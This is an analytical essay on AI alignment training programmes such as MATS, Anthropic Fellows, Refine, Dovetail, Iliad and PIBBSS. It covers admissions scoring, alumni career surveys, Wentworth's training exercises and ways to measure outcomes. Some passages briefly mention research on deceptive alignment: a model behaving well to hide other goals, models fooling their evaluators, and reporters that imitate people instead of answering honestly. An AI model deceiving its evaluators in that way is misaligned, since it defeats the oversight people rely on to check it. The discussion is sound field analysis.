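The scoring formula gives the critics a little more support. For the empirical track, MATS based 50 per cent of an applicant's score on research skills, 35 per cent on technical execution and 15 per cent on soft skills. Mathematics counted for a fifth of technical execution, or 7 per cent of the total. If an applicant's experience was distant from the streams she applied to, MATS multiplied her research score by 0.6. A physicist whose experience counted as distant would lose a fifth of her total score, even with full marks in every category. The formula suits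 mentors who need someone to start running experiments in June, but it makes the largest track harder to enter for the kind of person Wentworth most wants in the field.

Admission figures also leave out anyone who never applied. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a physics doctoral student wrote that applying to MATS was their only lead but sounded like "a great way to end up doing streetlight research". If enough people who care about the hard parts reason like this, the critics' warning will help cause the problem it describes.

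The selection Wentworth describes mostly happens after people are admitted to a programme. Alice got into hers, but his account implies that after a round or two of funding she will have left technical alignment research while Bob is still there. Testing this would require a record of their careers.

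## Where former apprentices work and what that shows

Most public evidence on former apprentices' careers comes from MATS. It mainly shows how many stay in AI safety, which is a broader category than work on the hard parts of alignment.

### How many stay in the field

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49 per cent had a job or internship in AI alignment or *control*, which means preventing harm from AI systems that may be misaligned. Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. One person worked on *capabilities*, which means making AI more powerful.

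The 72 alumni who replied were 46 per cent of the total, so about 85 of roughly 157 didn't reply. Of those who did, 56 were in the two alignment groups. The share of all alumni who worked on alignment therefore depends heavily on what the other 85 were doing.

| Assumption about the 85 who didn't reply | Share of all alumni working on alignment |
|---|---|
| None worked on alignment | 36% |
| They were half as likely to as those who replied | 57% |
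| They were just as likely to | 78% |
| All worked on alignment | 90% |

The first and last rows show the extreme cases, and both are very unlikely. But people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably somewhat below 78 per cent.

A second survey allows a rough check on how unusual the respondents are. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. An unsigned analysis, from the same set as the reports on admissions, covers 106 of these replies and cautions that they skew towards engaged and successful alumni. MATS also tracks its fellows' publications whether or not they answer surveys, and its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives those figures by cohort.

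For the cohorts from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25, 49 of the 63 respondents, or 78 per cent, reported a publication. In the tracker, the figure for everyone in those cohorts is about 75 per cent when each cohort is weighted as in the survey. So respondents had published hardly more often than their cohorts as a whole. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tracker covers several more months of publications, and a fellow can publish her summer's work and then leave the field.

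MATS has since given higher figures. In the call for its summer 2026 cohort, Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, wrote that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. MATS gave nearly the same figures elsewhere for alumni in general. The 75 per cent figure for alumni from before 2026 is slightly lower, perhaps because many of the newest alumni were still in the extension or looking for work.

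In 2024, MATS said it was finding out where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80 per cent figure comes from that search, non-response is a much smaller problem than it was in the survey. But MATS doesn't explain the method in its announcements, and "AI safety or security" is a wider category than alignment.

### How many went into capabilities

The survey is much weaker evidence on capabilities. Only one of the 72 respondents reported working on them, but 85 people didn't reply, so the answers alone can't rule out a share above half. MATS first published the share as 7 per cent, then corrected it because it had wrongly included two people from outside the four cohorts and two who had replied after the cut-off. Counting the two late replies would make it 3 out of 74, or 4.1 per cent, though MATS objects that other alumni also replied late.

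Two of the three alumni who chose this category worked at Anthropic on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a language model. One of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, so the category may not fit. MATS adds that people on the safety teams of AI companies generally chose alignment or control.

A more pessimistic figure appears in the comments under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by someone at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving who funds training programmes. One commenter used the 2024 survey to calculate that about 3 alumni work in capabilities for every 100 in safety jobs. Another, who is unnamed in the copy of the discussion but presumably works at MATS, wrote that long-term career data showed 8 of "our alumni" in safety roles for every 1 in capabilities,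 which would be 12 or 13 for every 100.

If 80 per cent of alumni work in safety, a ratio of 8 to 1 implies that about 10 per cent work in capabilities. Alumni who went into capabilities may have been less likely to answer the survey, or some may have moved there later. The comment includes no counting method, so it is better used as a reason to doubt the 1.4 per cent figure than as a replacement for it.

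### The first job

Moving into the field can take a while. About five months after MATS's spring 2024 extension ended, 18 of its 36 fellows answered follow-up questions. Eleven were working full time on AI safety. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for a doctorate, and three had no paid work. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a company that builds the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. One fellow joined such a company, but in a technical job outside safety.

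At the end of the extension, most respondents said they had worried about their technical readiness. They mentioned that top companies wanted three to five years of software or machine learning engineering experience. A fellow who sees that requirement in job adverts has a good reason to spend the next year improving her engineering, whatever she thinks about the hard parts of alignment.

Companies can also hire the fellows they train. Anthropic reports that over 35 per cent of fellows from its past cohorts joined the company to work full time on AI safety. In an earlier job advert, it said that over 40 per cent had received a full-time offer. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the share with offers at 25 to 50 per cent, depending on the cohort. People easily confuse offers with hires, and the Longterm Wiki, a reference site of uncertain reliability, lists the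 40 per cent as people Anthropic hired.

These figures show that the programme helps Anthropic recruit, but not what the recruits work on. For LASR Labs, SPAR and ARENA (a five-week training programme in London), the wiki mentions accepted papers and some former participants' employers. This is even weaker evidence of what most participants went on to do.

### What alumni say they gained

The unsigned analysis of the 2025 survey also counts the benefits MATS alumni credited to the programme. Its table lists 32 mentions of better research or technical skills, 30 of a stronger résumé, 24 of professional connections and 21 of a reference from a mentor. Yet the text below it describes connections and the résumé as dominant, with skills named less often.

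The text is wrong about the largest single benefit, though it is right in a looser sense, since connections, references and the résumé together got 75 mentions. That total slightly favours contacts and reputation, because the list has three options for them and only one for learning. Skills also came first in the 2024 survey. When MATS asked how it had helped alumni who got past a first job interview, 49 per cent mentioned skills and 38 per cent mentioned career credentials that others could recognise.

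Alumni believe they learned something, which is some evidence that apprenticeships teach skill. But they have no good way to check this, and they may credit a job offer to their skill when the employer mostly trusted their mentor's reference.

The employer figures in the same analysis aren't usable. Its table implies that about 101 of the 106 respondents (95 per cent) worked for an AI safety organisation and about 86 worked for a frontier AI company. A company's safety team could count as both, but the text gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more for safety organisations. The table also puts all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension at frontier companies, though MATS had found almost none of that cohort there about a year earlier. They could have moved since, but an error in the table seems more likely.

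### Why "works in AI safety" is the wrong category

None of these figures measures how many alumni work on the hard parts of alignment. The category "works in AI safety" includes people who work on other problems, and it can leave out some who work on the hard parts. The table lists some of the jobs and plans that alumni described in the 2024 survey and how each relates to the hard parts.

| What the alumnus described | Would "works in AI safety" include it? | Could it be work on a hard part? |
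|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents at MIRI, informed by current AI | Yes | Yes, on most critics' definitions |
| Splitting neural networks into parts, as a step towards a theory of agents | Yes | Yes, if the later steps happen |
| Joining Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic to study models deliberately trained to misbehave | Yes | Depends on whether the results would hold for a model that can fool its evaluators |
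| Founding a company that sells an AI safety product | Yes | Possible, but the description gives no sign of it |
| Research outside alignment at a university, with alignment in spare time | Probably not | Yes, depending on what the spare-time work is |

The survey shows that at least one of the 157 alumni, the one at MIRI, worked on something most critics would accept as addressing the hard parts of alignment. Only a few described work that clearly doesn't, so the true share could be almost anywhere from 1 per cent to well over half.

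People also disagree about which research counts as alignment and which as capabilities. In the discussion that contains the 8 to 1 ratio, one commenter suggested that some alignment research belongs on the capabilities side, because a method that controls today's models but won't work on much more capable ones may mainly help companies build those more capable models sooner. Someone who accepts this would count many more alumni as working on capabilities, which would lower the ratio. The commenter also thought MATS mostly works on keeping alignment good enough for now, but granted that this might not be a mistake.

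Even a correct count would be hard to interpret, because people take the jobs that are available. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that iterators make up most of the field, while "no one is hiring" connectors, the people who turn theory into new research agendas. He explained that good connectors are usually already known and often run their own organisations. An apprentice who has just become able to do this work may find no employer for it, and would then be counted as another iterator.

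The alumni who work independently could be the exception, since no employer chooses their problem. In 2024 they made up 21 respondents (29 per cent). But they had the least security, and one respondent found living on short-term grants too stressful. It would help to know how many of the 21 were still working independently two years later, and whether those working on the hard parts of alignment were the first to stop.

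### Careers in both directions

Marius Hobbhahn's career is the most useful example for defenders of apprenticeships. According to the summary in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone gave him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work and began a doctorate, then paused it and joined MATS in early 2023. There he decided that the biggest problem was *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well to hide that it has other goals, and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research to build them.

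Hobbhahn says Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, which gave him time to develop a research agenda and people to start Apollo with. He chose his own problem, which critics say apprentices don't learn to do, but he had been preparing for years before he arrived. It is also disputed whether his problem is one of the hard parts of alignment. He studies models that deceive their evaluators, which is close to the vault problem, but Soares would expect tests on today's models to reveal little about a system that has taken the sharp left turn.

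Other alumni founded more theoretical groups. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to alignment. Simplex uses ideas from physics to study how models represent the world. Both try to understand neural networks in a way that might carry over to new systems, which is roughly what Wentworth asks for. When MATS asked what it had contributed to Timaeus, the answer was that this was very hard to say. Something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

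The alumnus who wants to split neural networks into parts gave the clearest version of the plan to start with tractable work. Finding the parts is meant to let interpretability research start properly, which would make a theory of agents possible, which would in turn make alignment possible. The plan is serious, but all three steps must succeed before it solves the alignment problem, and Ngo's recollection that the next step mostly never came is a reason to ask how far the plan has progressed.

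Neel Nanda moved the other way. His first AI safety internship was theoretical, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he describes it as useless in terms of impact. He then did experiments at DeepMind, which made the field feel like a real career, and later found at Anthropic that interpretability suited him very well. His account is consistent with what a critic could argue, that he turned away from a hard problem and found rewards elsewhere, and with a defender's reply that he recognised unproductive work early and stopped. His choice also affected the many MATS fellows he has mentored since.

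Careers can also change direction more than once. Gabriel Wu attended an interpretability bootcamp, applied for an internship at Redwood Research, worked with the Alignment Research Center and later joined OpenAI to work on alignment. Classifying him by employer could have shown a move towards theory one year and away from it the next.

Some apprentices stay where they trained. Adam Kaufman did MATS at Redwood, liked it enough to take time off university, and has worked there since. Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, which had only about five participants, and then stayed to run the programme. He has a doctorate in physics, which is roughly the technical background Wentworth thinks newcomers need for the hard parts of alignment. He now helps other people do research, which may well be more useful, but it means one fewer physicist is working on those parts directly.

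Only one alumnus quoted in the survey directly describes an effect on research into the hard parts of alignment. They wrote that without MATS they would probably have learned more programming, but would also probably have spent some time later on the theory of agents. They thought their total time on programming would have been about the same either way. The programme seems to have displaced some theoretical work in this case, although the answer is too short to show what replaced it.

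These careers show that a former apprentice can found a theoretical research group, stay on a mentor's team or end up training more powerful models, but not how often any of this happens. MATS could report the same few success stories whether 10 (about 2 per cent) or 100 (about 22 per cent) of the 446 people who had been through it by early 2026 worked on the hard parts. The person who collected several of these accounts says they are to some extent cherry-picked, and chose people who seemed to be doing high-impact work, which would exclude anyone who gave up on the vault problem and left.

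Readers also can't tell from the accounts how much the programme mattered compared with other influences. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents mentioned university groups 82 times and MATS 6 times. MATS was still small, and many respondents had never attended it, so these counts don't measure how well it worked. But they suggest that many people's interests took shape before any apprenticeship could affect them.

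### Classifying the work

A better count would classify alumni by what they work on, not by who employs them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* assigns each organisation a category and estimates that there were about 620 full-time technical AI safety staff in 2025. Sorting by organisation works for measuring the size of the field, but it would not work here because the same company can employ both someone who tests jailbreaks and someone who studies how to check a successor's plan.

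A researcher could begin with the 157 alumni of the first four cohorts, who have had the most time to change direction. The researcher would collect each person's recent publications and ask them to describe, in three sentences, the problem they are trying to solve and how their work would help. The researcher would then remove names and employers and give the descriptions to two readers, one who favours short empirical projects and one who is critical of them.

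The readers shouldn't have to agree on which problems are hard. They could first record facts about each project, such as whether it needs an answer key and whether its main product is a measurement or a definition. Then they could apply several definitions of hard problems separately. One might include only work on AI whose goals fail to keep up with its abilities, as Soares would want. Another might include any attempt to check answers that people can't judge, and a third anything that reduces the number of faults in deployed systems. They would then report the share of projects that meets each definition. If it were 3 per cent on the strictest and 60 per cent on the loosest, both sides would at least know that they disagreed about the definition.

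Because of the selection effect that Wentworth describes, the survey should ask not only about former apprentices' current jobs but also whether they have ever spent three months or more on a hard part of alignment, and why they stopped. If many tried and left when their money ran out, that would point to funding. If hardly anyone tried, that would point to what people wanted when they arrived or what they learned during the apprenticeship.

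At half an hour per description, two readers would need 157 hours in total, about two working weeks each. Finding the people who don't reply would take more work. Even a complete count would cover less than five years of anyone's career after MATS, and a defender of apprenticeships could reasonably say that some people need longer to reach the hard parts.

### Applicants who just missed a place

A count would give the rate among alumni but not the programme's effect. In MATS's analysis, application data such as coding scores and education predicted fairly well which fellows would later publish, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts. MATS warns that these figures are probably too high, because it tested the predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them. Still, some of what looks like a programme's effect probably reflects differences between fellows that existed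 before it started.

The fairest comparison available for former apprentices is with applicants who nearly got in. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 600 reached the last stage, where each stream ranked its candidates. MATS worked down the lists, making offers to roughly 120 people at first and putting others on a waiting list. The last person to get an offer from a stream is likely to be similar to the next person on its list. If people who just got in go on to work on the hard parts of alignment more often than those who just missed out, the programme is a plausible cause. If they do so less often, that would support the critics.

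Researchers should compare applicants by whether they got an initial offer, even if some declined it and others were later admitted from the waiting list. Otherwise the most determined applicants would all end up in one group. Even then, the comparison would be less reliable than one based on a lottery, since mentors presumably had a reason for ranking some applicants above the cutoff.

A more serious difficulty is that many applicants who narrowly missed a place will join another programme or get into MATS on a later attempt. The comparison would then show what MATS adds over the next best option, not what an apprenticeship adds over having none. Kidd has argued that the right comparison is with a junior researcher who gets a grant, moves to a city with many safety researchers and emails potential mentors in the hope of a reply. Some of the rejected applicants will do that, so the study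 should record what each of them did after being rejected.

One cohort is too small for this comparison. In summer 2026, 40 applicants who had selected the empirical track and 39 who had selected theory were ranked but received no offer. Some had selected both, so there were between 40 and 79 near-misses. Suppose 10 per cent of near-misses go on to work on a hard part of alignment, and the programme raises this to 20 per cent. A study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would take three to five cohorts of this size. MATS runs three a year, so it could have enough people within two years, though their careers would take longer to develop.

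If work on the hard parts is much rarer, the comparison becomes impractical. To detect a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, each group would need more than 1,100 people, or at least 14 cohorts. But the count of alumni alone would then show that hardly any apprentices go on to work on the hard parts, whether or not the programme is responsible.

MATS has the ranked lists, but it has a stake in the answer. Kidd has written that he would rather a capable independent team did the analysis than a programme or its funders, provided the team understands AI safety strategy as well as data. Before making any offers, MATS could help by asking applicants for permission to contact them in three years.

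## Programmes designed to train people for the hard parts

Anyone who thinks short empirical projects prepare people badly for the hard parts of alignment should be able to name a better alternative. Several people have tried to build one, including John Wentworth, who ran his own training programme inside MATS two years before he accused the field of streetlighting.

### Teams of three

In summer 2022, Wentworth trained about a dozen people at MATS, using methods he described in *MATS Models*. He put them in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a *distillitator* (from "distiller" and "facilitator"), who draws ideas out of the other two in conversation and writes them up. He split the work this way because people with even two of these skills are rare.

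Wentworth wanted theory and experiment side by side. There are far too many possible theories to search by thought alone, so theorists need data to rule most of them out, and experimentalists need theory to decide which of countless experiments to run. He also encouraged team members to do each other's jobs some of the time.

The programme lasted three months, and the first three weeks or so went on exercises.

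### From a party to a conjecture

In one exercise, participants work in pairs to turn a hunch into a mathematical claim. One person has the hunch, and the other asks for examples and repeats back what they have understood, without adding ideas or arguing. Wentworth's example starts with someone planning a small party.

1. She tells a concrete story. Ten guests could each spend the evening in, say, twenty different ways. That makes 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible evenings, and she wants one of them.
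2. She makes a claim about the story. All her invitations must name the same time and place, because if half of them differ there is no party.
3. She states it generally. To steer part of the world into a small set of states, a system's actions must "point in the same direction". Her partner asks what kind of thing a direction is.
4. She writes it formally. Let *X* be how the evening turns out, and let *P′* be a probability distribution over evenings on which the party succeeds. Each action gets the score E[log *P′*(*X*)], which is high if the action tends to lead to evenings that *P′* makes likely. Her claim is that many of her actions must score near the top of the available range.
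5. She "wiggles" the example, changing one detail to see whether the formula and the party respond in the same way.

Suppose she doesn't care which night the party is on. Before any other invitations have gone out, an invitation for Friday then gets the same score as one for Saturday. She could choose ten invitations that each score well and still split her guests between two nights. The formula no longer captures what her hunch was about, so she has to revise it, for instance by scoring each invitation in light of those she has already sent.

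This gives her prompt feedback on forming a concept, which researchers usually wait years for. But she can only learn from the party whether the formula captures her hunch, not whether the hunch is true of AI systems or would help to align one.

### Strategies, failures and patches

In another exercise, about 15 people wrote out the "game tree of alignment". They listed strategies for aligning AI, how each would fail, how to patch the failure, how the patch would fail, and so on.

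One branch might start with the diamond in the vault, where the players move from extra cameras to a trained reporter and then can't tell an honest reporter from one that imitates people. Another branch starts with getting an AI to do alignment research. That fails if its reviewers can't tell a sound proposal from one that is only persuasive, so the players suggest asking the AI what it really expects the proposal to do, which again requires an honest reporter.

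The exercise is meant to expose such recurring problems. Wentworth's main example is *ontology identification*, finding what in an AI's internal picture of the world corresponds to the things people care about, such as the diamond. He writes that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, arrived at essentially this problem by different paths. According to Wentworth, Christiano got there within months of adopting a similar method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends.

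Three people converging is some evidence that the problem is central, but not much, because the field is small and researchers read each other's work. Wentworth was also the one who judged that their three problems were the same. Many participants in the exercise complained that the shared document had become unmanageable.

### Experiments that show more than yes or no

Wentworth's participants also practised designing fast experiments. He wanted them to find a way of observing the system that would answer their question and might also show them something they hadn't thought to ask about. He told them not to aim at settling a single hypothesis, since a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information.

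A team could check whether nearly all the information in one part of a neural network passes through a single channel by plotting the *singular values* of a matrix that describes that part. These values measure how strongly the part responds to changes in different directions. One large value followed by tiny ones would mean there is a single channel, and three large values would mean there are three.

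An apprentice whose probe tracks sentence length without her knowing it could use the same idea. If she only checks whether the probe scores above 90 per cent, she will find that it does and move on. She will notice the problem if she sorts her statements by the probe's output and reads down the list, because the statements will get longer.

A programme built around the hard parts still had its participants write code and get quick feedback. In one exercise, they estimated how long each block of a program would take to run, then ran the program to check. Critics who want people to work on the hard parts needn't object to experiments themselves, and enjoying experiments doesn't mean a newcomer has chosen the easy problems. The exercise in experiment design would be hard for another programme to copy, though, because it depended heavily on Wentworth's comments.

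### Five years of bad ideas

In September 2022, Wentworth wrote that most newcomers to alignment start with the same few bad ideas. He guessed that about 75 per cent of those from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. Those with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent schemes in which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour, as he did with his own first idea.

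He estimates that a newcomer takes about five years to get from that first idea to plausibly useful work. He thinks people get there faster if they look for flaws in their own plans, and more slowly if they spend their time on the technical details of one approach. If he is right, a year of short-cycle projects on a mentor's agenda could slow an apprentice down.

Wentworth believed his programme had saved the median participant about three of the five years, and that most of its content could work for many more people. He called this impression very tentative and subjective, and there is a further reason to doubt it. He judged participants by how good their project ideas seemed to him, after they had spent two days practising how to predict what he would say about an idea. That practice will naturally lead people to ideas he likes better. Wentworth replied to a similar worry that he had chosen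 this format to keep his views separate from theirs. He said one participant would sometimes answer his objections by remarking that the imaginary John had said the same, which suggests that the participant had anticipated the objections and still disagreed.

The estimate also depends on him being right about which ideas are bad. If using AI to help align AI is a sound strategy, learning to dismiss it made a participant's judgement worse.

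Wentworth suggested measuring how often people change projects because their understanding has changed, which would depend less on his taste. He granted that this measure would stop working if people aimed for it. It would also count Alice as a success when she gives up on the vault problem and moves into governance, although Wentworth later argued that departures like hers are the main explanation for what went wrong with the field.

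A better test would be to look at what the participants are doing now. If they were three years ahead in autumn 2022, most should have been doing plausibly useful work by autumn 2024. Wentworth's accounts of the programme date from 2022, which is too early to show whether they were. MATS's 2024 survey included the summer 2022 cohort, but it reported alumni by type of job, not by mentor.

### Recruiting people who already know enough

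By December 2024, Wentworth had largely given up on training. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wrote that he had tried it to some extent and now thought nothing could replace years of technical study. He therefore wants the field to recruit people already at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. He doesn't require the credential, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He would also keep the recruits mostly separate from the current field, in a community whose members reward progress on the core problems.

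His verdict deserves some weight because he had put a lot of work into training and presumably wanted it to succeed. But he had never tried the full version. In 2022, he had written that producing researchers with skills like his own would take more like a year, and that three weeks left out both a large body of mathematics and science and practice on famous unsolved problems. Wentworth had spent at least a month on each of five such problems, including the Collatz conjecture (a simple-looking puzzle about whole numbers) and beating the financial markets, always aiming to solve it outright. He thinks this builds habits such as looking early for signs that an approach is working.

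His evidence that physicists can see where to start is also weak. He says many of the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, were making progress, but people who saw no way to start on such problems would have had little reason to attend.

### None out of five

In 2022, Adam Shimi ran a more ambitious incubator, Refine, at Conjecture, an AI safety company. It aimed to produce conceptual researchers with research agendas radically different from existing ones. Shimi reports in *What I Learned Running Refine* that two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. Another was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as zero out of five.

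Refine did well by softer measures. Participants published about 25 posts, and every participant said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some participants had worked in alignment before they joined. Other researchers' comments were negative.

Shimi blamed himself for much of the shortfall. He had advertised on the usual websites and chat groups, so he could not have expected to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He had also spent too much of the programme on discussion. In hindsight, he would have started with a broad survey of the field and had participants find as many flaws as possible in their models of alignment, much as Wentworth did with the game tree.

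He also came to doubt the goal of training people who might find a new approach, because it left the hard question to the next generation and he thought he had a promising way to work on it himself. He planned no further cohorts.

A cohort of five can't show much either way. Even if each participant had a one in four chance of founding a radically new agenda, which would be a very high rate, a cohort that size would still produce none about 24 per cent of the time. Refine is useful as evidence because Shimi had a demanding target and reported that he had missed it, which hardly any other programme has done.

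### Programmes running in 2026

Three organisations now offer newcomers an alternative to the standard empirical apprenticeship. Iliad, which also organises the conference Wentworth praised, runs a course and a research fellowship. Dovetail is a small group that works on *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they behave. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) brings in researchers from other fields. The organisation behind it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

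| Programme | Selection | Length | Output | What is known of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive | Mathematical ability; 16 of 40 applicants in April 2026 | 3–4 weeks | Coursework | Too recent for careers |
| Iliad Fellowship | Mathematical ability | 11–14 weeks | Mentored research in applied mathematics | Too recent for careers |
| Dovetail | Mathematics and commitment to agent foundations; 3 of 14 applicants in its first round | 10 weeks | Explanatory posts, some theorems | Small results, no papers when the first round was reviewed |
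| PIBBSS | Doctoral or postdoctoral level, many fields; about 20 per cohort | About 3 months | A mentored project and a symposium talk | Over 73 alumni, with careers described only in general terms |

The Intensive covers one topic a day, from deep learning to agent foundations. Iliad describes it as similar to the ARENA course, but with more mathematics and less coding. It still offers some practical work, as students could choose between a sheet of mathematical problems and ARENA's practical introduction on the reinforcement learning day.

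Iliad's organisers select people by "estimated mathematical strength", according to *Announcing* (2026), a notice about its autumn programmes. Their bar has been much lower than Wentworth's. One commenter had taken university courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. An organiser replied that this would probably have been enough in April. If Wentworth is right about physics postdocs, a four-week course will leave such a student years short of his bar. But the course could show people with strong mathematics what the problems are, which may be all they lack. Demand seems to be growing, since Iliad (2026) cited the number and quality of its applicants when it added three more fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December.

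*Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* is the most candid published account of teaching theory. In it, Alex Altair, a former MATS scholar who leads Dovetail, reviews the group's first fellowship. The four fellows wrote four explanatory posts, two with small original results and two opinion pieces. Altair found that they spent most of the three months getting up to speed, as had happened in an earlier project he led, so he extended the fellowship by four months.

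Altair paid fellows a total of about $24,000 at $25 an hour, which comes to 240 hours each, or six full-time weeks spread over the three months. A MATS fellow works about twice that in a summer. Altair also admits that he couldn't keep up with four technical projects and that he had not yet produced a result of his own in three years of research. Later fellows had more time. Dovetail (2025) offered ten weeks with a possible extension to a full year, paid for by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and *Research Fellowship (2026)* lists another ten-week round. One fellow's closing talk, announced in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, extended a theorem that general agents must contain a model of their world. The extension covers agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them.

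PIBBSS comes closest to following Wentworth's advice to recruit people who have already studied for years, though it recruits from many fields besides physics. PIBBSS (2026) invites neuroscientists, ecologists, philosophers and others to its first winter fellowship, which runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. After its first cohort in 2022, PIBBSS reported what it called preliminary evidence that people from such varied fields were more willing to stay in alignment than sceptics had expected.

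In 2024, the programme moved somewhat towards work on current models. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* reports more senior fellows, more publication-ready results and more projects on present-day machine learning than the year before. Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at least 7 out of 10. Critics of the field could see the shift as the same drift towards work that gives visible results, but it could equally mean that experienced researchers found experiments useful. The ratings don't help decide between these explanations.

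Career data don't help much either. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined over 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, PIBBSS and several in governance. Preliminary results suggest that about 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety, and over 10 per cent went on to do another fellowship. Its author was still looking for collaborators to study what difference the programmes had made.

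### A month with no output

In 2026, a seminar called AFFINE tried to remove all pressure for results. Thirty people spent a month discussing the foundations of alignment, and the organisers promised not to judge them by what they produced. Participants taught each other much of the material, using an app where they could list topics they were willing to explain.

According to AFFINE, participants didn't at first believe the promise and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers had more success when they told people plainly to do ambitious theory and to avoid anything they could make much headway on in a month. This suggests that newcomers arrive with the habit of producing visible results, so a programme can't remove it just by dropping the final paper.

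Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. The organisers put little weight on such numbers and warn that people who focus on them too long start trying to raise them. They point to the many whiteboards that participants filled, but these are no better evidence of progress than short papers are.

### Advice for people who try anyway

TsviBT wrote advice for people who want to work on the hard parts, but isn't convinced that they should. TsviBT thinks that stopping the development of more capable AI matters more, and that raising human intelligence is a better use of effort. Some people aren't suited to research on the hard parts, and TsviBT would rather they say openly that it demands too much of them than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that it addresses those problems.

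For those who do try, the main advice is to invent proposals and break them five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. Beginners should mostly do this with complete proposals for a safe and useful AI. Someone who works on a single component can assume that another component will handle the difficult part, and may never notice that every component is designed on the same assumption. When a proposal fails, they should ask what wider class of proposals fails for the same reason, and then try to refute their answer.

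TsviBT also wants newcomers to find out which questions they are leaving to other people's judgement, and so recommends that mentors keep their advice abstract, like a climbing coach who tells a pupil to try a wider range of methods instead of saying where to put a foot. This is nearly the opposite of giving an apprentice a project and steering it to publication. A beginner who gets only abstract advice could flounder for months, and TsviBT doesn't know whether the people who received such advice have succeeded.

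### Three routes, one standard

A newcomer can start with experiments, theory, or both. PIBBSS projects range from philosophy to machine learning, so the programme doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table.

| Route | What it mainly teaches | How it can fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments first (most of MATS, Anthropic Fellows) | Running experiments, designing tests, reading results | People keep choosing problems that give results, or move on too late | Many papers and safety jobs; unknown share working on hard parts |
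| Theory first (Refine, Dovetail, AFFINE) | Framing questions, making definitions, breaking proposals | People finish nothing and lose funding, or build on a mistake no test exposes | None of five at Refine's target; small results at Dovetail; self-ratings at AFFINE |
| Both together (Wentworth's teams, Iliad Intensive) | Turning ideas into tests and learning from the results | Too little time for either; few mentors can teach both | Wentworth's own estimate for about a dozen people; Iliad too recent |

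The first row has by far the most evidence, but it is mostly about output. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and most have published their work. It would be unfair to hold Dovetail's lack of papers against it because, as Altair points out, three months is rarely enough to produce anything publishable in agent foundations, while someone who trains a small model to test a hypothesis can often write a coherent paper whatever the result.

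Critics have to be as strict with the programmes they like as with the ones they criticise. If a MATS fellow's belief that her research taste has improved is weak evidence, so is an AFFINE participant's belief that the seminar changed how they see alignment. If a small experiment on current models doesn't count as progress on a hard part just because it might lead somewhere, neither does a small theorem about agents.

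Shimi's target, founding a radically new agenda, is the strictest standard anyone has applied. If one in a hundred MATS alumni had met it, that would be four or five of the 446 people who had been through the programme by early 2026. At that rate, a programme with five participants, like Refine, would produce no such founders 95 per cent of the time. Refine's result therefore doesn't show that it did worse than MATS, but no result from the theory-first programmes shows that they do better. Critics who tell newcomers to avoid empirical apprenticeships are relying on an argument about incentives, not on a record of success in other programmes.

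Whatever the third route's results so far, it has the advantage that an existing apprenticeship could try parts of it with little effort. Fellows could spend their first three days on the game tree, in small groups so that the document stays readable, and write down before and after which project they would choose. If hardly anyone changed their choice, the programme would have lost three days. If many did, it would have to let them switch projects, which it couldn't do if mentors had already fixed them.
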